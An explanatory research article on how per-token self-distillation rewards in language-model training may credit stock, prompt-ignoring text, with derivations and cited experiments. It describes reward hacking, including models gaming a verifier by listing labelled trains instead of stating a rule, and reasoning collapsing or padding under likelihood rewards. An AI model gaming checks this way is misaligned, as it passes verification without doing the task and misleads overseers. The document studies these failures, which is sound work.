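# Reward hacking through input-generic responses: when a learned credit signal rewards answers that ignore the prompt

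## Training language models from feedback

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward stands for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. Language models can do something similar. Several training methods from 2026 reward each word of a model's answer by how much more probable that word becomes when the model is also shown feedback, such as the correct answer or the output of a failed test. An answer can earn this reward by solving the problem, but it may also earn it through stock phrasing that would receive the same reward on almost any problem, which is reward hacking. Whether and how often this happens depends on how these methods assign credit to individual words.

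### Prompts, responses and tokens

A language model takes in a text prompt (written x; many papers call it the input) and writes a response (y). The response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the vocabulary of the open Qwen3 models at about 150,000 tokens.

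Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A token with a 100% chance has a log-probability of 0, one with a 50% chance has −0.69, and one with a 1% chance has −4.6. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, so a token's log-probability rises by 1.39 whether its chance goes from 10% to 40% or from 1% to 4%.

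Training adjusts the model's weights so that some tokens become more likely in their context and others less likely. When a program can check the answer, as in coding or mathematics, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task, the program scores the attempt, and training reinforces what scored well. The hard part is deciding which tokens to reinforce.

### One score for a thousand tokens

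Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used method of this kind and shows the difficulty clearly. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and each gets a score r, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then compares each response with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. If a failing program is a thousand tokens long and its only error is one wrong character in a loop bound, GRPO penalizes the 999 correct tokens as much as the faulty one.

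The method still works because these errors partly average out. A correct line of code appears in both passing and failing programs, so training pushes its probability both up and down, while a real mistake appears mostly in failing programs and is mostly pushed down. If all eight responses open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence cancel (exactly, in the plain version of the method). But averaging requires many samples and some variety in the scores. When every response in a group gets the same score, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. This is normal on hard problems, where every attempt fails.

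The problem is worse for long responses. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, wrote in a post on its Composer 2.5 model that a single run of a coding agent can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes a final reward a very noisy guide to where the run went wrong.

### The model as its own teacher

One remedy is to train a separate model that scores intermediate steps, but this requires step-by-step annotations or much more sampling. Another is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher's predictions token by token, but the developers of a leading model may not have a stronger teacher.

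On-policy self-distillation gets a signal for every token out of the model itself. ("On-policy" means that the model trains on responses it wrote.) The version that matters most here is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It runs as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, eight in the main experiments.
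2. Feedback (z) arrives: text that exists during training but not in later use, such as an error message, a test result or a correct answer.
3. The training program builds a longer prompt out of the original one, the feedback and an instruction to solve the task, and places the model's original response after it. The model generates nothing new. It only computes how probable each token of its old response is, now that the feedback is in view. In this role the model is the self-teacher; without the feedback it is the student.
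4. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the self-teacher's. Training pushes the token up if the difference is positive and down if it is negative.

In symbols, the token at position t receives the self-distillation reward

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the model and y with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens already written. If a token had a 60% chance without the feedback and has a 6% chance with it, its reward is −2.3.

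Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a small task. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model returned a range that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the answer was re-scored with the feedback in view, most tokens kept nearly the same probability. The negative values were on the few tokens that made the range wrong, even though the feedback contained no corrected program. The method relies on models being better at spotting a mistake when given a hint than at avoiding it.

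SDPO also uses the self-teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student could have written and did not. This brings in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the next token,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is the log of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, averaged over tokens in proportion to their probability under p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the self-teacher splits it 90 to 10, the divergence from student to self-teacher is 0.51. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the roles gives 0.37. SDPO's basic loss adds up the divergence from student to self-teacher over all positions. Reducing this loss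 produces exactly the pushes in step 4, for the alternatives as well as for the chosen token. In practice, the program computes the divergence at each position from only the 20 or 100 most likely tokens, plus one term for all the rest. The science and tool-use experiments used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure, for stability.

Only the student learns from this loss. If the self-teacher were trained on it too, it might close the gap by becoming more like the student and ignoring the feedback. A teacher that is always the newest version of the student still changes with every update, and errors can compound. When Hübotter and colleagues tested this arrangement on coding problems, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%. A slowly updated copy, whose weights moved 1% of the way towards the student's at each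 update, reached 49.3%, and a related method that blends the initial and current teachers' predictions reached 50.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the teacher stable. Letting it improve adds a little, though the slow copy's gain over the frozen teacher is within the margin of error.

### Feedback in three kinds of task

What the self-teacher has in view varies a good deal between tasks. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, print an example for each of their three benchmarks:

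| Task | Prompt | Text added for the self-teacher | Response for re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Given rectangles on a plane, find the height at which the area above equals the area below | A correct program from the same batch, if there is one; one test with output 5 where 4 was expected; another that stopped on a division by zero | The model's own faulty program |
| Science question | Which of four statements describes the function of certain methyltransferases (a type of enzyme)? | "Correct answer: B" | Reasoning that ends in answer A |
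| Tool use | A user asks for a random picture of an axolotl | A note that the model called the image-search function and that the expected call was the random-image function | The model's reasoning and its call to image search |

The coding feedback describes one particular problem in detail, while "Correct answer: B" would fit a large share of four-option questions. In both cases the self-teacher also has the original prompt, so it can connect the feedback to the question, but the coding feedback itself contains much more information about the task.

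In their own science and tool-use runs, Hübotter and colleagues assumed that the environment returned only a score, and used a successful response from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. Their results on those tasks therefore don't show what happens when the feedback is a bare answer letter.

### Results, and why the method spread

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition-style programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched that score with a quarter as many generated responses. The setup appears to train and test on the same 131 problems. Half of each problem's tests supplied the feedback, and all of the tests were used for the final score. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods had the same conditions, but the scores measure how well each method learns these problems more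 than how well that learning carries over to new ones.

The science and tool-use experiments did hold out separate test questions. SDPO averaged 70.2% on them, against 66.6% for GRPO, across five subjects and two models. But after five hours of training, GRPO was ahead in biology on both models and in tool use on one of them, Olmo3-7B-Instruct.

SDPO's responses were also about three times shorter on average. On one chemistry question, a GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO-trained model wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. This is some evidence that self-distillation doesn't reward every kind of padding, since at least one familiar kind of filler became rarer.

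Hübotter and colleagues tested how much of SDPO's gain comes from crediting tokens separately by averaging its rewards over each response, so that every token got the same reward, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helps even without token-level credit. Crediting tokens separately improved results further. The content of the feedback also matters. After 60 training steps, runs with only the environment's output reached 39.9%, runs with only a correct solution reached 42.6%, and runs with both reached 48.3%.

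SDPO works poorly with small models, which are bad at using the feedback they are given. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. On very hard problems, the self-teacher was useful even when it could not solve the task. In a test on 19 such problems, its initial accuracy was zero on most of them, but repeated rounds of re-scoring still led the student to solutions.

These results, and the fact that the method needs no larger teacher, partly explain why the idea spread so fast. Robert and Qader report that a similar method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which shows the teacher a reference solution, appeared independently within days of SDPO. By August 2026 they had counted more than two hundred works in the field. Companies have adopted the idea too. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by inserting short textual hints at the point where a run went wrong, a technique that TechTalks' *How Cursor’s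 Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies as self-distillation.

### Reward hacking, and the place of the prompt

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, describes reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts, without improving the intended outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a stricter, formal criterion, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Neither definition requires intent to cheat, so a model is reward hacking if it learns to write long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality.

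*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets an agent bypass the task, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. If self-distillation has either problem, it is a flaw in the reward. The model would write text that scores well under the formula above but does little for the task, without breaking any rules or escaping a sandbox.

The reward is meant to pick out the tokens that help solve the prompt, but it measures how much a token's probability rises when the feedback is added to the context. The two could differ because the self-teacher is conditioned on the prompt, the feedback and sometimes a complete correct solution at once, and a rise in probability does not show which of them caused it. For example, if the response and the correct program in the feedback both begin with an import statement, the import line may well become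 more likely, and this might happen for any programming problem. GRPO partly guards against this because wording shared by all the responses in a group gets no net push. SDPO scores each response against its own feedback, and nothing in its formula cancels what the responses have in common.

Shen and colleagues propose a correction called CREDIT. They start by asking whether the tokens in a response would still earn the same credit if the prompt were replaced with an unrelated one while the response and feedback were unchanged.

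## What a reward based on feedback likelihood measures

Swapping in an unrelated prompt is a useful test only if we know what the reward measures. Shen and colleagues show that, under one assumption, a token's self-distillation reward equals how much easier the token makes the feedback to predict.

### From the token's probability to the feedback's

Suppose there is a single probability distribution P over pairs of a response y and a feedback text z, given the prompt x. The probability that the next token and the feedback occur together can then be written in two ways:

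$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)\; P(z \mid x, y_{<t}) = P(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

$$r_t = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log P(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \log P(z \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The middle expression is the self-distillation reward. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right-hand side, which is the increase in the feedback's log-probability once the token is written. If seeing the feedback doubles a token's probability from 30% to 60%, then writing the token doubles the probability of the feedback. The training program never computes the feedback's probability. It calculates the reward using only the probabilities of the response's tokens.

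The rewards also add up neatly. The feedback's log-probability after one token is the starting point for the next, so the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t} r_t = \log P(z \mid x, y) - \log P(z \mid x) = \mathrm{PMI}(y; z \mid x)$$

For example, suppose the feedback has a 20% chance before the response starts, and three tokens change that chance to 40%, then 30%, then 60%. The rewards are ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 and ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Their sum is ln 3, or 1.10, because the feedback ended up three times as likely as at the start.

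PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two outcomes occur together than they would if they were independent. It is zero for unrelated outcomes and negative for outcomes that tend to exclude each other. *Purified OPSD* (2026) traces the measure to Church and Hanks, who used it in 1990 to find words that often appear side by side. Anti-Self-Distillation, a training method for mathematics, starts from the same identity.

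If the identity holds, a response's total reward can't exceed −log P(z | x), because the feedback's probability can't exceed 1. In the example, this limit is ln 5, or about 1.61. A model therefore can't increase its reward indefinitely by padding. Once a stock phrase has made the feedback likely, repeating the phrase can add little reward.

### What this probability refers to

For most of the feedback in these experiments, P(z | x, y) is not the chance that response y would really receive feedback z. In the Python example from Hübotter and colleagues, the feedback is "Don't include n." A program that includes n is more likely to receive that complaint. If the reward tracked the real chance of the complaint, the faulty tokens would have received positive rewards, but they received negative ones.

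The explanation seems to lie in the self-teacher's prompt, which presents the feedback and then asks for a correct solution. The self-teacher's probabilities therefore describe what the model would write after seeing the feedback. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x, y) measures how well the feedback z fits with y as the answer that follows it. This is an inference from the formula and the prompt template, though Shen and colleagues note that the feedback need not be caused by the token that receives the credit.

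This affects how closely the reward tracks success. Ideally, a token's reward would be how much writing that token raises the log-probability of a correct final result. Shen and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the self-distillation reward equals this ideal when the feedback is a plain "pass" that appears only after success. None of their benchmarks use feedback of that kind. In the multiple-choice science questions, the feedback is the correct letter, which is fixed by the question whatever the model responds. The response can only shift the model's implied belief towards that letter. Such a shift will often accompany a correct answer, but the identity doesn't guarantee it.

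The comparison also reflects everything else in the self-teacher's longer prompt, including headings and instructions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes re-scoring the same responses with different material in the teacher's prompt, such as a bare answer, a full solution or an unrelated solution. The signal changed with the kind of material, and the paper warns that a larger gap between teacher and student is not necessarily more useful for training.

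*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. A model with 1.7 billion parameters continued from partial responses that had gone wrong. It reached the correct answer 37% of the time without help, 77% when shown the reference solution, 37% with an empty reference, and 32% with an unrelated one. The useful part of the teacher's advantage therefore came from the solution, not from the extra wording around it. That wording could still change the probabilities of individual tokens without affecting accuracy, and the reward would include those changes.

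### The assumption of posterior compatibility

All of this relies on a single joint distribution P over responses and feedback, but a language model produces two separate sets of token probabilities, one with the feedback in its prompt and one without. Shen and colleagues assume that both sets are conditional probabilities of P at every position. They call this assumption posterior compatibility, and say that it is a way of interpreting the model and that training doesn't guarantee it.

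One can test the assumption, because if a joint distribution exists, the student's probabilities must be a weighted average of the self-teacher's probabilities under each possible feedback, with P(z) as the weights. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives option A a 90% chance when told that A is correct and a 20% chance when told that B is. Without a hint, it must then give A between 20% and 90%. If it gives 97%, no weights can produce that figure, so no joint distribution exists. The program would still compute a reward, but that reward would no longer be a change in the log-probability of anything.

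Shen and colleagues ran this check on 100 four-option materials-science questions for each of two models. Each letter was the correct answer to 25 questions. They forced the response to begin at the answer, so that the next token had to be a letter. They recorded the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D without a hint, and again after telling it that each letter in turn was correct. They then found the weighted average of the four hinted distributions that was closest to the unhinted one. The residual is the sum of the absolute differences between the two over the four letters.

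| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a residual below 0.001 | 100% | 80% |
| Median residual with the best weights | 0.000000009 | 0.000000035 |
| Median residual with equal weights | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Largest weight falls on the model's own unhinted answer | 100% | 96% |

In the last row, the recovered weights followed the letter the model preferred without a hint, even when that letter was wrong. P(z) in the identity is therefore the probability the model implicitly assigns to the feedback, which may be quite different from the true probability.

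The perfect result for Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check was very hard for this model to fail. If a model follows every hint completely, its four hinted distributions put all their weight on A, B, C and D respectively, and a weighted average of those can match any unhinted distribution. Qwen3-8B came close to this, with a median probability of 0.986 on the hinted letter even for the hint it followed least.

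The assumption failed more easily for OLMo, mostly on questions where the model ignored the hint and leaned towards D whatever it was told. Shen and colleagues argue that these cases don't count against the assumption, because the question is ill-posed when the model ignores the feedback. That seems too generous, since the assumption is supposed to hold for all feedback, including feedback that a model uses badly. On these questions, the identity doesn't describe the reward.

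The check also covers only one position in the response and four of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It doesn't cover tokens in the middle of an argument, or long feedback such as a failed test. The identity also requires the feedback's implied probabilities at successive positions to fit together as one belief that each token updates, which can't be checked at a single position. Shen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the result as support for a way of interpreting the reward.

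Theory gives some reason to expect compatibility after certain kinds of training. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that when the teacher's extra information can vary, the student that minimizes the KL divergence from teacher to student matches the average of the teacher's distributions, which is the condition in the check above. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the information hidden from the student, so training the student more can't remove it. But SDPO's basic loss uses the KL divergence from student to teacher. Its optimum is a geometric average of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to sum to 1, which generally doesn't satisfy the condition.

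### The extra term from a slowly updated teacher

The identity is exact only when teacher and student have the same weights. With a slowly updated self-teacher, the reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_ref is the slow copy and π_θ the current student. The first part is the rise in the feedback's log-probability, as judged by the slow copy. The second compares the copy with the student when neither has seen the feedback, so it contains no information about the feedback at all.

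Say the student now gives a token a 50% chance, while the copy gives it 40% without the feedback and 60% with it. The total reward is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, made up of 0.41 from the feedback and −0.22 from the lag. The lag part pulls the student back towards its recent behaviour.

This pull is small while the copy stays close to the student. It can grow throughout the run if the teacher is frozen at the start of training, a setup Hübotter and colleagues also tested. The reward then increasingly mixes credit for predicting the feedback with a penalty for moving away from the original model. SDPO and CREDIT both have this extra term, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

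### In what sense training maximises the reward

Self-distillation is not well described as learning to collect as much reward as possible, which is what the term "reward hacking" suggests. The reasons below are mostly deductions from the formulas, not experimental findings.

Shen and colleagues point out that for any fixed feedback, a token's expected reward under the student's own probabilities is at most zero. It equals minus the KL divergence from student to self-teacher, so it reaches zero only when the two distributions match and every token's reward is zero. In the earlier example, where the student is at 50 to 50 and the self-teacher at 90 to 10, the rewards are 0.59 for the favoured token and −1.61 for the other, which average −0.51 under the student.

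The reward for a token therefore shrinks as training makes the token more likely. When the student reaches 80 to 20, the favoured token earns only 0.12. If the student overshoots to 95 to 5, the token earns −0.05 and training makes it less likely. With a fixed bonus of 0.59, the best policy would be to write the token every time. If a stock phrase is more likely with the feedback in context, self-distillation raises its probability only to the self-teacher's level.

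That level can move because the self-teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. If a phrase becomes habitual in the student, it may also become more common in the self-teacher, which would raise the target. A frozen teacher prevents this drift. In the coding runs by Hübotter and colleagues, frozen and slowly updated teachers reached similar accuracy, so any drift did little visible harm there.

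The update also doesn't optimize the total over a whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) derives the full gradient of the self-distillation loss. The student's weights affect that loss through the probabilities at each position and through the partial responses the student tends to reach. The gradient therefore has a local term and a second term that accounts for each token's effect on later disagreement with the teacher. SDPO keeps only the local term.

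In the earlier numerical example, the second token lowered the feedback's chance from 40% to 30%, and the third raised it to 60%. The second token may have set up an argument that the third completed. A method that maximised the total would credit the second token with the whole change from that point on, ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. SDPO credits it only with its own change, ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. SDPO therefore gives an opening phrase no credit for the useful text it leads to, and reinforces a stock phrase only if the phrase itself becomes more likely given the feedback.

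Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the local update, which ignores later consequences, stays at an average task reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. They also show that moving towards a better teacher can make a student worse. In their example, which has an excellent, a mediocre and a bad option, the teacher chooses the excellent option more often than the student does but almost never chooses the mediocre one. The update therefore strongly suppresses the mediocre option, and some of the freed probability can go to the bad one.

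The paper's method, DistIL, uses a different loss and restores the credit for later tokens. After five hours of training with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on four science subjects, compared with 73.0% for SDPO. With OLMo, the averages were 71.9% and 68.8%. Because DistIL makes both changes at once, these gains don't show how much the missing credit matters.

So SDPO never selects a response for having the highest total PMI. If reward hacking occurs, the student would more likely be learning the self-teacher's response patterns, including those that don't help without the feedback.

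### Rewards that a model can maximise outright

A related family of methods does select responses for making an answer likely. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, the model writes out its reasoning and the program then appends the reference answer from the dataset. The reward is the probability that the model gives to this answer:

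$$R = \pi(a^* \mid x, y)$$

where a* is the reference answer and y here stands for the reasoning alone. Training compares this number with the average for other attempts at the same prompt, and reinforces the whole piece of reasoning if it did better. It also trains the model to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with more weight where the answer was already likely. The average reward can climb all the way to 1, and there is no teacher's level at which the push stops. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

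When only one answer string is correct, this reward has an advantage over a pass/fail check because it gives the same expected update with less noise. The probability of that string equals the model's expected pass rate after the reasoning. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 30% of the time therefore gets a reward of 0.3, where a pass/fail check would give 1 on some tries and 0 on the rest. VeriFree roughly matched training with a separate verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two versions of Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.9% and 47.0%.

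Later work often uses the logarithm of the same probability. *GeneralThinker* (2026) does so to get a finer signal than pass or fail. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the reward in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* and found that only the log-probability worked for both short mathematical answers and long free-form ones.

But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on mathematical proofs, where the answers are long, the reasoning almost disappeared. Its average length fell from 474 tokens to 9 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 226 to 5 in a Qwen model, and these counts include formatting marks. The trained models assigned the reference proofs about the same likelihood as a model trained to answer without reasoning. Before this training, shorter reasoning already went with a higher likelihood of the reference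 answer, which explains why the reasoning began to shrink. On problems with short answers, the reasoning became shorter at first and then recovered its length. The models did become better at predicting the answers, so it would be a stretch to call this reward hacking. But it shows that selecting whole responses for the likelihood of an answer can lead a model to produce practically the same reasoning section for every prompt.

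Rewarding the likelihood of the response is much worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment that added a bonus for responses that passed an automatic check and had high probability under a reference model given the request. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a rating of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177, a sign of heavy repetition. Self-distillation is partly protected against this because its reward subtracts the student's log-probability of each token, so text that is predictable both with and without the feedback earns nothing.

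RLPR, by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tries to remove credit that the reasoning hasn't earned. It starts from the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer, because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single unlikely word. If one token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold but the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then computes the same score for the answer with no reasoning in front of it, and subtracts:

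$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r')$$

Here r is the score with the reasoning, r′ is the score without it, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. As a result, responses no longer all get a high reward when the answer is easy to guess from the question. Yu and colleagues found that dropping this step lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, two sets of mathematics and science problems.

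The subtraction doesn't remove credit for generic reasoning text, because r′ depends only on the question and the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer scores 0.3 with no reasoning, 0.6 after a few stock sentences about working carefully, and 0.8 after an argument about the actual problem. RLPR's rewards are 0.3 for the stock sentences and 0.5 for the argument, so the gap between them is 0.2, the same as before the subtraction. In a method that compares responses to the same prompt, a constant like r′ cancels out, so the subtraction matters only through the clipping, which sets the reward to zero when reasoning lowers the answer's score.

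Yu and colleagues report that the reward had almost no correlation with response length (−0.06 on average), which suggests that padding alone doesn't raise it. However, they measured this on responses sampled from an existing model, not on responses optimized to increase this reward.

PMI has the same gap. It subtracts log P(z | x), the feedback's log-probability before the response begins, which is also the same for every response to a given prompt with the same feedback. Both corrections account for how predictable the answer was from the question, but neither measures whether the response would have made that answer more likely under a different question. Shen and colleagues therefore split the self-teacher's signal into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't.

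## Responses that ignore the prompt, and when crediting them is reward hacking

Shen and colleagues make this split by comparing the real prompt with others from the training data. For a token v at position t, the generic baseline G is the self-teacher's average log-probability when an unrelated prompt x′ takes the place of x. The feedback and the earlier part of the response stay the same:

$$G_t(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x', y_{<t}, z)\right]$$

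The specific remainder S is the difference that the real prompt makes:

$$S_t(v, x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z) - G_t(v)$$

S and G add up to the self-teacher's log-probability, so the self-distillation reward is S + G minus the student's log-probability. Shen and colleagues do not split the student's term. The student never sees the feedback, so any shortcut that comes from the feedback must be in the self-teacher's term.

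Suppose the self-teacher gives a token an 80% chance under the real prompt, and 80%, 40% and 10% under three unrelated ones. G is the average of the natural logarithms of the last three probabilities, −1.15. S is the logarithm of the first probability minus G, or 0.92. If S is near zero, the real prompt makes little difference to the token. If S is negative, the real prompt makes the token less likely than unrelated prompts do.

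Because G averages logarithms, a single odd prompt can change it a lot. For example, a token with an 80% chance under nine unrelated prompts and a 0.01% chance under a tenth has an S of 0.90. This is almost the same as in the first example, even though the token is likely under nearly every prompt.

*Purified OPSD* makes a similar split without averaging. It subtracts the predictions of a teacher that sees the reference solution but no question, leaving the part of the teacher's correction that depends on the question.

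### Likely everywhere, or credited everywhere

The swap test that motivates this split concerns credit, but S and G compare likelihoods. A token that is likely under every prompt may not receive credit under every prompt.

A token has generic likelihood if the self-teacher assigns it about the same probability under unrelated prompts as under the real one, so that S is near zero. It has generic credit if the feedback raises its probability by about the same factor under unrelated prompts as under the real one. The credit under an unrelated prompt x′ is the self-distillation reward with x′ in place of the real prompt x.

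Five made-up tokens show how the two can differ. The percentages give each token's probability, first without the feedback and then with it. The teacher and student have the same weights.

| Token | Real prompt | Unrelated prompts | Credit, real prompt | Credit, unrelated prompts | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stock phrase | 10% → 40% | 10% → 40% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
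| A word from the problem's topic | 20% → 40% | 1% → 2% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| A routine step the model tends to forget here | 45% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A step that only this problem needs | 10% → 40% | 1% → 1% | 1.39 | 0 | 3.69 |

S is zero for the common word, the stock phrase and the routine step, but only the stock phrase receives credit on every prompt. The topic word has both a high S and generic credit. Generic credit is what matters for reward hacking, because training does not reinforce a word that receives no credit, however common it is.

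No probability can exceed 100%, so a token that the student already writes 90% of the time can earn at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Phrases the student already writes often therefore can't earn much credit. Large generic credit has to come from text that is fairly unlikely without the feedback and much more likely with it.

The same definition applies to a whole response. The response's total credit is its PMI with the feedback, and that credit is generic if the PMI would be about as high under unrelated prompts.

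### Hard cases

In one coding example from Shen and colleagues, the raw reward is about as high on the word "import" and on the opening "To solve this problem efficiently" as on the choice of algorithm. After the split, the reward on the import and the opening mostly fades. But a program that uses a library crashes without its import line, while the opening could probably be removed without harm. The definitions put both in the same class because they sort text by how it depends on the prompt, not by whether it is useful.

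A required answer format is generic for a different reason. Every science prompt in these experiments tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer between certain tags, so the tags stay just as likely when the prompt is swapped for another science question. A response can therefore follow the prompt closely and still count as generic, if it follows a part that all the prompts share.

The correct answer can be generic too. A self-teacher that sees "Correct answer: B" will lean towards B on almost any four-option question, as Qwen3-8B's behaviour in the compatibility check suggests. B therefore probably has both generic likelihood and generic credit. But it is also the token that decides whether the response is right, so crediting it when B is correct is clearly not reward hacking.

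Whether a refusal counts as generic depends on which unrelated prompts it is compared with. "I can't help with that" is generic if every prompt in the batch asks for something dangerous, but specific to the dangerous prompt if most of the others are ordinary requests. The refusal is equally right in both batches. A model that refuses everything would also write it, so we can only tell whether a model has learned when to refuse by looking at its answers to other prompts.

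Text specific to the prompt can also be wrong. In the coding example, the model proposed using a median for a problem about binary strings. S was negative for the word "median", which required the self-teacher to detect the mistake. If it had missed the mistake, the word could have had a high S because it was specific to this prompt, and the split would have classed it with the good reasoning.

A response can also cheat while depending entirely on its prompt, for example by copying an answer that the prompt accidentally contains. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models facts about some trains, said which ones were going east, and asked for a rule that explains the directions, such as that eastbound trains carry a red car. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, and the verifier accepted the lists because they reproduced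 every label.

Helff and colleagues caught these lists by renaming the trains and checking the same output again. A real rule still works because the renamed task is the same problem, but a list doesn't. Swapping in an unrelated prompt also changes the task while keeping the response fixed, but it would not expose the cheat, because a list of this problem's trains would lose its credit just as a good response should.

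### What reward hacking requires

Shen and colleagues call generic credit a shortcut and don't use the term reward hacking. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The self-distillation reward stands in for solving the prompt.
2. Some generic text earns a high reward.
3. That text does not help to solve the prompt.
4. Training moves the model towards such text at the cost of real performance.

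A formal definition makes the last premise more precise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, meaning ways of choosing actions; here a policy is a version of the model. Write J₁ for a policy's expected total reward under the proxy and J₂ for its expected total under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

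$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two rooms has the higher true reward. If the proxy gives equal reward for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

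In that example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once policies can also choose at random, with any probabilities, reversals are almost unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards then avoid reversals only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof covers finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Showing that the self-distillation reward is hackable would therefore mean very little, since nearly every imperfect reward is. Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Supporting the fourth premise requires two versions of a model from an actual training run, the later one with a higher reward and worse performance.

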